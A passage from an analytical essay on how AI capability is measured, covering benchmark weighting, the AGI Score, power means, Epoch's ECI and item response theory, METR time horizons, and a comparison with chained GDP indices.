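Noahpinion accepts that Chollet may be right about a ceiling on learning efficiency, but replies that companies could still run huge numbers of AI systems at once, and that these could find patterns in far more data than any person could handle. A measure of learning efficiency could therefore level off while a measure of completed work kept rising. Forecasters who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether "intelligence" will keep rising, because some use it to mean learning efficiency and others completed work.

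### Whether every task list is arbitrary

The social scientist Blair Fix compares general intelligence to "general performance" in an essay on his blog, *Economics from the Top Down*. He defines intelligence as computation in a very broad sense, which includes predicting the path of a ball to catch it. By this definition, no list of tasks can be complete, because someone can always invent another. Fix compares claiming to have a complete list to claiming to have written the longest possible sentence, which anyone can extend with "and then". IQ tests avoid the problem by leaving out most of what people do. Fix thinks the tests follow everyday speech, in which people call a mathematician intelligent and a musician talented, and that this is no basis for a scientific measurement.

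Fix also argues that the number of tasks tested changes how much people seem to differ. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 10,000 times as many chess positions per second as the program that beat the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1967. Perhaps Kasparov was 10,000 times better than Dreyfus at chess, Fix says, but he wasn't 10,000 times better at everything, so his lead would shrink as the test included more activities.

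He simulated this with 10,000 imaginary people and up to 10,000 tasks, measuring inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when everybody is equal and close to 1 when inequality is extreme. The index was about 0.38 with one task, and it fell almost to zero as he added more tasks on which performance was unrelated. He then made each task correlate at 0.99 with the next one on the list, and inequality still fell sharply. He concludes that general intelligence is an artefact of measurement, even if abilities are strongly correlated.

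The best reply is that most abilities in his second simulation are barely correlated. If neighbouring tasks correlate at 0.99, tasks 100 places apart correlate at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and tasks 500 places apart correlate at less than 0.01. On a list of 10,000 tasks, about 90% of pairs are further apart than that. Almost all human mental tests, by contrast, correlate positively with one another. If every pair of tasks correlates at r, the variance of an average over n tasks is r + (1 − r)/n times the variance of a single task. When r is 0.4, the variance of the average never falls below 40% of a single task's variance, however many tasks are included.

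The correlations between tasks also make the choice of tasks less important. Suppose two people independently choose n tasks each from a pool in which every pair correlates at r. The correlation between total scores on the two lists will be nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). If r is 0.4, this is 0.87 for lists of 10 tasks and 0.97 for lists of 50. If the tasks were uncorrelated, the totals would be uncorrelated at any list length.

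This reply works only for tasks in the pool. Fix is right that nobody has tested people on the full range of human activities, and adding music, sport and social skills might lower the correlations a lot. In a comment under the essay, he also says he would have no problem with IQ tests if people treated them as arbitrary measures of ability. That is a much smaller disagreement than his title, *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist*, suggests.

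Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate strongly enough that almost any reasonable set of tasks will rank a current model above one from three years ago. But the leading models are often only a few points apart, so the choice of tasks can determine which comes first.

### An index of useful work

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of nine tests in four areas, each of which counts for 25%:

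| Area | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for business tasks | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates work in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long PDFs | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of real projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks by typing commands | 10% |
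| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks by typing commands | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers hard knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

Artificial Analysis chose to give coding and science equal weight in its index, and the scores themselves don't justify that choice. The company says it wants to reflect how people use AI today, which is a reasonable aim, but giving each of the four categories a quarter of the weight is at best a rough guess at that use. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index consists mainly of text in English, and images, speech and other languages are tested separately, so they have no weight in the index.

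Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Six models each led at least one test, and Astra led both science tests. If science counted for half the index and the other areas kept their relative weights, Astra would probably come first.

The new version added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, revised three other tests and removed three, including GDPval-AA, in which models produce documents and spreadsheets. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company had added GDPval-AA in an earlier overhaul. Tests with secret questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on, now make up 60% of the index.

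These changes had a large effect on "open-weights" models, whose parameters anyone can download. In version 4.3, the best of them was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 12 points behind, but its developer has not yet released the weights. The best model that people can already download is 26 points behind.

Two tests account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi is 25 points behind Opus on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15% and so contributes 3.75 points, and 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10% and contributes 3.1. The new list may include more of what open-weights models are bad at. Another possible explanation is that their developers had trained for the old public tests and that secret tests exposed this, but neither of these two tests is secret.

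The choice of questions within a test matters too. The full CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, Astra scores 72% and Kimi 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models can solve the 30 easier questions, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 69%, a gap of 15 points. Leaving out easy questions helps separate the best models, but it makes the differences between them look larger.

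Even with the tasks and weights fixed, a model's score depends on its effort setting. Opus scores 58 at its highest setting, at a cost of about $10 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at about $1. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27 per task. Opus is therefore slightly ahead if cost doesn't matter, but far behind on a budget of about a dollar per task.

### Ten abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took their task list from psychology. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their AGI Score covers ten abilities based on a later version of Carroll's hierarchy. Each ability makes up 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

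| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so changing the weights can change the size of the improvement, but no positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

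Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Even with equal weights, the overall score depends on how the abilities are divided. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory. Combining them into one, and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 65% and GPT-4's from 27% to only 29%. Psychologists found these divisions by studying how people differ, but the benchmark studies showed that AI models can differ in other ways.

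The score also has a maximum for each ability. A system that proved important new theorems would still get no more than 10 points for mathematics. The cap suits the score's purpose of measuring how close a system is to matching an educated person. The score would be a poor way to track AI systems that are already far better than people at some tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

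### When strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth, long-term memory, would have an AGI Score of 90%. Whether that is too high depends on the rule for combining scores. Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 30 on three abilities, and another scores 68 on all three. The arithmetic mean, or usual average, is 70 for the uneven system and 68 for the even one. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, is about 62 for the uneven system and still 68 for the other. Changing the type of mean reverses the ranking, even though the tasks, weights and scores stay the same.

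Both rules belong to a family called power means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p determines how far a high score can make up for a low one. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

| Rule | p | 90, 90, 30 | 68, 68, 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 70 | 68 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 62 | 68 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 54 | 68 |
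| Lowest score | −∞ | 30 | 68 |

The right rule for combining scores depends on how the work uses the abilities. Suppose each score is the percentage chance of success at one kind of step. If every job needs only one ability and the three kinds of job are equally common, the uneven system succeeds 70% of the time and the even system 68%. Strengths can make up for weaknesses because the jobs are separate.

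If every job needs all three abilities, and success at one step doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing a job is the product of the chances at each step. The uneven system succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24%, of the time, compared with 31% for the even one. The geometric mean gives the right ranking here because it puts systems in the same order as the product of their scores. But if a person can reliably do the third step, the uneven system succeeds 81% of the time and the even system only 46%. An AI system that works with people can therefore be very useful despite a weakness that would make it unreliable if it worked alone.

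On FrontierCode, an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, however good the rest of the code is, because code that breaks a project shouldn't be merged. The Artificial Analysis index then adds FrontierCode results to those of other tests, so a model can make up for a low coding score with a high physics score.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous to uneven systems. In his view, general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, so a system that can't store memories isn't general, however high its average. He calculates the power mean for exponents p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, rather than choosing a single rule. On Hendrycks and colleagues' data, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24% by this measure.

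GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage, which would make its whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing the zero with 1% would have given about 39%, although no realistic memory test could distinguish a score of 1% from one millionth. Fourati also considers a future model that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise to about 55%. A forecaster using the geometric mean could therefore mistake one new feature for a sudden leap in general intelligence.

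Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 a score of 24%. He supports it by pointing out that GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Those scores are closer to 24% than to the model's arithmetic mean. This is weak evidence, because a puzzle score depends on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

His argument that abilities depend on one another is better, but it doesn't clearly support a heavier penalty. If poor memory makes a system worse at reasoning, its reasoning score may already be lower, in which case the penalty would count the same weakness twice. The penalty makes more sense if the reasoning test is so short that it needs no memory, while the real job takes weeks.

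### AI models on the IQ scale

The AI IQ project converts AI models' benchmark scores into IQs. Its creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, groups 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026). A model's overall IQ is the unweighted average of the four groups. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 came first with about 136.

A person with an IQ of 136 scores higher than about 99% of the population. AI IQ instead uses "hand-calibrated difficulty curves" to convert each benchmark score into an IQ. Benchmarks that Shea considers easy, or likely to have leaked into training data, can't raise a model's score above 100. The site deliberately lowers the estimate when results are missing, so a new model's score might rise just because it has been tested on more benchmarks. *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that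 the site calls IQ a metaphor.

Supporters told VentureBeat or wrote on social media that the charts were easier to understand than another large table and matched their experience of the models. Critics complained that Shea hadn't published the exact curves, and that AI abilities are too uneven to summarise with one number. One critic pointed out that GPT-5.5 had reached the top of a difficult knowledge test but still failed half of ClockBench, which tests reading clocks, a skill most people would reasonably expect of someone with an IQ of 136.

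Another project, TrackingAI, gives models an IQ test from Mensa Norway that contains only abstract patterns. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 on that scale and about 131 on Shea's. The two figures come from different tasks and different ways of converting scores, so they don't measure the same thing, even though they appear to.

The curves also affect how fast AI seems to improve. AI IQ gives GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, a score of about 75, so the best models gained roughly 60 points in 30 months. Shea could have got a much faster or slower rise from the same results by using different curves. A statistical model can estimate such curves from the scores, but this also requires assumptions.

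## Comparing AI systems over time on one scale

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that no fixed list of tests can track AI for long. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model in the same calculation. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the approach comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

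Gregory Lewis's Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) argues that the resulting scale of AI progress can rank models but can't measure the distances between them.

### From scores to capabilities

Ho and colleagues, whose paper sets out the method behind the index, predict every score with one formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score of model m on benchmark b, from 0 to 1.
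- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. The slope is steep if all the questions are about equally hard, and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

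Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 1, and two models score 88% and 27% on it. Since σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(−1) is 0.27, the first model is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Comparing two models that never took the same test requires other models that took both. In this invented example, the easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

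| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | – | −1 |
| Q | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| R | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| S | – | 88% | 5 |

The easy test gives the capabilities of P, Q and R. Q and R are 1 unit apart, and their scores on the hard test are also 1 unit apart on the curve, so the hard test has a slope of 1 too. R got 50% on the hard test, so the test's difficulty equals R's capability, which is 3. S got 88%, which puts S 2 units higher, at 5. S is therefore 6 units above P, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts that S would get about 99% on the easy test and P would get about 2% on the hard one.

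Real scores never fit this neatly. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all together by computer to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They add a small penalty for large values to discourage extreme estimates. In their paper, they estimate 255 numbers from 1,324 scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variance in scores.

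The weights come from the calculation and are not set by hand. A test counts most for models whose capability is near its difficulty, and a steep test, where a small difference in capability changes the score a lot, counts more than a shallow one. The choice of benchmarks still matters because each enters the calculation as a single score, even MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

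The scale's zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences between them matter. Halving them all and doubling the slopes also leaves every prediction unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed both the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretched and shifted the scale so that these models scored 130 and 150. One unit in the paper is worth about 24 points on the index.

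### Gaps in the data

The calculation uses only the available scores, so Epoch doesn't have to guess missing ones, but the links between tests can be weak. In Epoch AI's published scores for three mathematics tests, only five model versions had taken both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, and none had taken both GSM8K and FrontierMath. Those five scored 82% to 92% on GSM8K and 1% to 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The curve is nearly flat at its ends, so small differences in score there imply large differences in capability. With a slope of 1, scores of 1% and 7% are as far apart in capability as scores of 50% and 88%.

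Other benchmarks help connect these three, and Epoch requires at least four results before it rates a model. Even so, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models do well on them yet.

The missing scores aren't random. Developers can choose which results to publish, though Epoch tries to limit the effect by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. As Lewis understands it, models without vision get no score on image tests, rather than a zero. That seems fair, just as it is fair not to give a blind person a picture test, but it means a serious limitation can leave a model's index score unchanged.

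Many models also have several effort settings. Epoch publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark, so that value may combine scores from different settings. In an earlier release, Epoch rated the settings separately and gave GPT-5 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, although the high setting had scored better on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Differences of a fraction of a point therefore mean very little.

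Epoch's own uncertainty ranges are much wider than that. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Since GPT-5 is fixed at 150, Gemini was probably ahead, but its lead could have been from 1.5 to 8.4 points. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly without being retested.

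### What one point means

In the formula, a gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A score of 50% is odds of 1, and a score of 73% is odds of about 2.7. Each unit of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on a test with a slope of 1, and by about 7.4 on a test with a slope of 2.

If every test had the same slope, a unit would mean the same thing everywhere. Elo ratings in chess work like this: a lead of 100 points gives a player an expected score of about 64%, whether the two players are beginners or masters. AI benchmarks have different slopes, so a point on the ECI has no such fixed meaning. It is easier to interpret through the scores of actual models:

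| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath (Tiers 1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 101 | 21% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 141 | – | 69% | 7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

As the index rose from 130 to 141, scores rose by 62 percentage points on OTIS Mock AIME but only 6 on FrontierMath. From 141 to 150, scores on both rose by 18 percentage points.

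Ho and colleagues also suggest using the gap between familiar models as a unit. On their scale, o1-mini at its high setting is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. Many people were less impressed by that jump than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although Ho and colleagues estimate that the later jump may be twice as large. They suggest that people may have got used to the improvement gradually because there were more releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and they note that the estimates for older models rest on little data. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, that the distances come from the statistical model and nobody should expect them to match people's impressions.

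### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch's claim that the scale has equal steps depends on the logistic curve, which makes going from 27% to 50% the same gain as going from 88% to 95%. Suppose instead that scores rise in a straight line, by 25 percentage points per unit, until they reach 0% or 100%. The four models in the invented example then have different capabilities:

| Model | Logistic curve | Straight line |
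|---|---|---|
| P | −1 | −0.92 |
| Q | 2 | 1.52 |
| R | 3 | 1.80 |
| S | 5 | 2.26 |

Both versions fit every score exactly and rank the models in the same order. But if P, Q and S were the best models of three successive years, the logistic curve would show steady gains of 3 units a year, while the straight line would show a gain of 2.4 units followed by one of 0.7, which would look like a sharp slowdown.

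The example exaggerates the problem because only Q and R link the two tests, and both are near the top of the easy one, where the two curves differ most. With dozens of benchmarks, there are usually others of intermediate difficulty. Lewis accepts that a different curve would mostly change the details and leave the overall trend much the same.

Still, we can't determine from the scores which curve is right. Lewis reports that when Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at the ends, it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, explaining 86.4% of the variance compared with 86.8%. The chess rating system switched to the logistic curve because weaker players won more often than the previous curve predicted, but AI benchmark results near 0% and 100% are too noisy to settle the question this way.

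Lewis also replaced each ECI value with the model's rank and found that the two correlated at about 0.97, so a graph of ranks over time looks much like a graph of the ECI. He doesn't claim that this discredits the index, since any set of fairly evenly spread numbers will correlate strongly with its own ranks. But ranks don't show how far apart models are, and how fast they rise depends on how often companies release models. The same improvement would raise the top rank by one if a company released it all at once, but by a hundred if it released it in a hundred small steps. A neat upward trend is therefore not evidence that a scale has equal steps.

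Sharper tests would not necessarily help either. Suppose every model above a certain capability passed a given benchmark completely, and every model below it failed completely. If all benchmarks worked this way, a model that passed the ten easiest would be better than one that passed only nine, but the results would not show by how much. The psychologist Joel Michell has raised this as a puzzle for psychological testing generally, asking whether imperfect tests ever measured distances between people if perfect ones would only rank them. Lewis thinks there may be an answer, because a partial score carries more information than a pass or fail. However, this works only if partial scores reflect ability and not just noise.

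Schools have had the same difficulty when linking tests for different ages to track children's progress. Depending on the linking method, children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence to show which is right. Those tests may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of children. The ECI links a wider range of ability using roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models.

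### Tests designed around current models

The calculation also assumes that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. A method called Mokken scaling avoids this assumption, but it only ranks the systems and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

The assumption matters because the tests change along with the models. Suppose AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of difficulty. Small improvements would then produce large gains in score, and progress might look as fast as ever. The formula can correct for this by giving the new benchmarks steeper slopes, but the estimated slope depends on the assumed curve, as the four models showed.

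Benchmark designers have current models in mind, because a test is most useful to them if today's models fail much of it and the next ones might pass. From 2024, many new benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and companies began releasing models designed for that kind of work. Lewis argues that these models may have risen on the index partly because the index had come to include more of the tasks they were good at.

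His evidence is that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty for large values. He suggests that this could explain some of the ECI's apparent speed-up in 2024, but rightly calls the evidence "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may really be better at separating models, in which case the formula correctly accounts for the difference. The older benchmarks' slopes may also look shallow only because most of the models in the data score close to the maximum on them.

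Tests have to depend somewhat on current models, because a test designed without regard to them would probably be so easy or so hard that they would all score about the same. Designers could reduce this dependence by choosing the subjects in advance and keeping the same mix of subjects when they make new tests harder.

### The same progress as a line and as a curve

METR, an organisation that studies how well AI systems can work on their own, measures capability in units of time. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is much like Epoch's:

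P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and α again controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR measures difficulty as human working time, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from other models' scores. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a LessWrong post, counts this as an advantage but objects to using a single proxy for every kind of difficulty.

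As Lewis's essay points out, exponential growth in time horizons and a nearly straight line on the ECI can describe the same progress. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If a model at 130 had a horizon of 10 minutes, the pattern would be:

| ECI | Time horizon | Gain in ECI | Gain in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 10 minutes | – | – |
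| 135 | 20 minutes | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 140 | 40 minutes | 5 | 20 minutes |
| 145 | 80 minutes | 5 | 40 minutes |
| 150 | 160 minutes | 5 | 80 minutes |

The horizon would also form a straight line if plotted on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height. The real data come fairly close to this. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. One commenter on the essay adds that steady gains in the ECI are already exponential improvements in another unit, because each gain multiplies the odds of success.

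The argument is about whether the time horizon or its logarithm should be called "capability". A time horizon is on a ratio scale, but treating it as capability has odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On this scale, a single update was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than eight between one minute and 293. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend. By a stricter standard, an 80% success rate, its gain in minutes was only about 40% as large as all earlier progress, though that still seems like a lot for one update.

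He suspects that the exponential growth reflects how people work. When a task gets harder for somebody, the time it takes tends to multiply. Better workers need some fraction of the time others need, and METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks taken from METR's code. The length of a task therefore depends on who does it. If human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, the time horizons of AI systems that improved at a steady rate would grow exponentially too.

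The best argument for treating the exponential growth in time horizons as a measure of progress is that employers pay for time. A system that can do tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much, even if nobody would call it twice as intelligent. So far, time horizons and productivity seem only loosely related. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the effect of AI on programmers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speedup of about 20%, and the second result has many caveats.

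Time horizons also depend on an assumed curve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve becomes steeper and drops below 50% at a shorter task length. A more reliable model would therefore be rated as less capable, which is a good reason not to take small differences in time horizon seriously.

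### What order alone can support

Lewis expected some resistance, but one commenter replied that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with him. Others questioned how much the problem matters. One said that temperature scales have similar problems, and that even the kelvin is partly a convention. Cooling something by one degree near absolute zero is far harder than cooling a warm room by one degree. The commenter argued that engineers manage by asking whether a measurement predicts the outcome they need, and that AI researchers should do the same with narrower questions.

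On LessWrong, where Lewis also posted the essay, a reader argued that the agreement between the ECI and time horizons partly validates both, just as correlations between different mental tests support IQ. Lewis agreed that it shows models with higher scores tend to do better elsewhere, but said it doesn't show that a given gain in score corresponds to a given gain in anything else.

If every measure is improving, the shape of the curve doesn't matter for many purposes. Somebody deciding whether to prepare for more capable systems needs to know only that they are coming. But one reader thinks AI models' writing hasn't got better, even though they have improved on measures such as grammar and vocabulary.

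A scale that only ranks AI systems can still show how far one lags behind another in time. If the best open-weights model reaches 145 on the ECI nine months after the best closed model did, it is nine months behind on any scale that keeps the same order, whereas "five points behind" depends on the units. The cost of reaching a given level and the amount of computation needed to train a model to that level can be compared in the same way.

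Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level can also stay the same when the scale changes. If 5 points on the ECI always equal one doubling of the time horizon, a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve for time horizons will reach any level on the same date. The forecasts diverge only if somebody draws a straight line on both graphs. Claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or has doubled depend on the scale, because they compare the sizes of gains.

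Lewis accepts that some scales are better than others, and that true capability is surely closer to proportional to the ECI than to the ECI raised to the power of 250. But many reasonable scales remain, and whether progress is accelerating depends on which one is used. He thinks economic measures are the least bad option, since people already care about money and jobs. A commenter agreed that revenue was a nice number, but noted that on current trends Anthropic's would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years. Measuring a trend on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, such as revenue, doesn't ensure that the trend will continue.

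### A continuous scale from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average with fixed weights, which makes it easy to understand, but scores from different versions aren't comparable because each version uses different tests. The environmental organisation Globaia had used the index for a chart of AI progress since 2023, but switched to the ECI because version 5 of the index re-scored only the newest models.

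When Artificial Analysis released version 5 in October 2026, it also launched the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one continuous scale. Like the ECI, the index uses item response theory. In principle, this lets the company replace a saturated test without starting a new series. Results from models run on both tests link the two, as Q and R did in the invented example, so the company doesn't have to run new models on retired tests or old models on new ones.

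Epoch's index combines its own results with those of developers and outside leaderboards, which may use different prompts and tools. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, which should make their scores easier to compare. But its scale depends more on one company's choice of tasks, and testing every model under the same conditions doesn't establish that the steps on the scale are equal.

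Artificial Analysis' chart of the Progress Index over time shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, which may also be expensive. Another chart in its *AI Trends* uses levels of the index as thresholds and tracks the cost per task of models that reach them. Lewis's objection does not apply to this use, because deciding whether a model has passed a threshold requires only that the scores can be ordered.

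## How GDP is added up, and how far the comparison with intelligence goes

Statisticians calculate GDP by multiplying the quantity of every final good and service by its price and adding up the results. "Final" leaves out whatever other producers use up, so a loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it doesn't count a second time. Suppose an economy produces only food and computer chips:

| | Food produced | Price of food | Chips produced | Price of chips | Total spending |
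|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| Last year | 120 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 130 |

Nominal GDP, which is total spending at each year's own prices, grew by 18%. It is a poor measure of growth because it would double if every price doubled and production stayed the same. Real GDP is meant to measure only changes in quantity.

For a single good, this is easy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces the official American figures, mostly divides spending by a price index. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods*, people spend $14 on something whose price has risen by 12% since the reference year, so the real amount is $14 / 1.12, or $12.50. But in the invented economy, food output rose by 20% and chip output rose a thousandfold. Combining the two requires weights, which prices can provide, but the prices changed too.

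### Old prices, new prices and chaining

One method, the Laspeyres index, values everything at the old prices. The last year's output is then worth 120 × 1 + 1,000 × 10 = 10,120, which is 92 times the first year's 110. Another method, the Paasche index, uses the new prices. The first year's output is then worth 100.01, because its single chip counts for 0.01, and the last year's is worth 130. By this method the economy grew 1.3-fold.

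Both sums are correct, but each relies on an odd assumption. Using old prices means valuing each of the thousand chips as highly as the only chip in the first year, while using new prices means valuing that single chip no more highly than the thousandth.

A compromise is to weight each good by its share of spending, averaged over the two years. This is the Törnqvist index:

growth = (food growth)^(food share) × (chip growth)^(chip share)

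Chips made up 9.1% of spending in the first year and 7.7% in the last. Their average share was 8.4%, which leaves 91.6% for food. Growth is therefore 1.2^0.916 × 1,000^0.084, or about 2.1-fold.

BEA uses the Fisher index, which is the square root of the product of the old-price and new-price figures. Applied to the whole period, the formula would give √(92 × 1.3), or about 11, which is far from both figures. Since 1996, BEA has instead compared each year with the year before and multiplied the yearly results together, which makes a chained index.

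Suppose the changes in the invented economy took ten years at a steady pace, with chip output roughly doubling each year and the price halving. In the first of those years, the economy grew by 10.7% at the old prices and 6.5% at the new ones, so the choice of prices matters much less. Multiplying ten yearly Fisher results together gives about 2.2:

| Method | Growth over the whole period |
|---|---|
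| Old prices | 92-fold |
| Fisher index in one step | 11-fold |
| Fisher index chained over ten years | 2.2-fold |
| Törnqvist index in one step | 2.1-fold |
| New prices | 1.3-fold |

Before 1996, BEA valued all years at the prices of one base year, which it moved forward about every five years. *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* (Jones, 2002), on the US national income and product accounts (NIPA), explains the problem with this method through the example of an economy that makes only computers and oranges. People always spend half their income on each. Computer output grows by 10% a year, and orange output doesn't grow.

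Measured at the first year's prices, this economy's growth starts at 5% a year and rises gradually towards 10%. The calculation values computers at their old, high price while their number multiplies, so oranges eventually hardly count, even though people still spend half their income on them. A chained index grows at a steady 5% a year because it weights each sector's growth by its current share of spending.

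The US economy grew by 6.6% in 1998 measured at 1992 prices, but by just under 4% according to the chained index.

Some observers disliked the change because they thought high technology was causing a growth spurt that the new figures would hide. *Chain-weighting*, Steindel's 1995 explanation of the new method, gives an example of why the old figures were misleading. A factory can switch from making widgets to making computers by turning a knob. In 1995 both products sell for the same price, so switching doesn't make the factory's output more valuable. But computers were more expensive than widgets in 1987, so the switch would raise real GDP measured at 1987 prices.

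Chaining also has a drawback, because the parts no longer add up to the total. Jones divided real investment in equipment and software by real GDP and got about 3% for 1950 and nearly 12% for 2000. This ratio is not a share of the economy and could someday pass 100%. The true share of spending rose from about 6% to about 10%.

### Whether GDP misses technological revolutions

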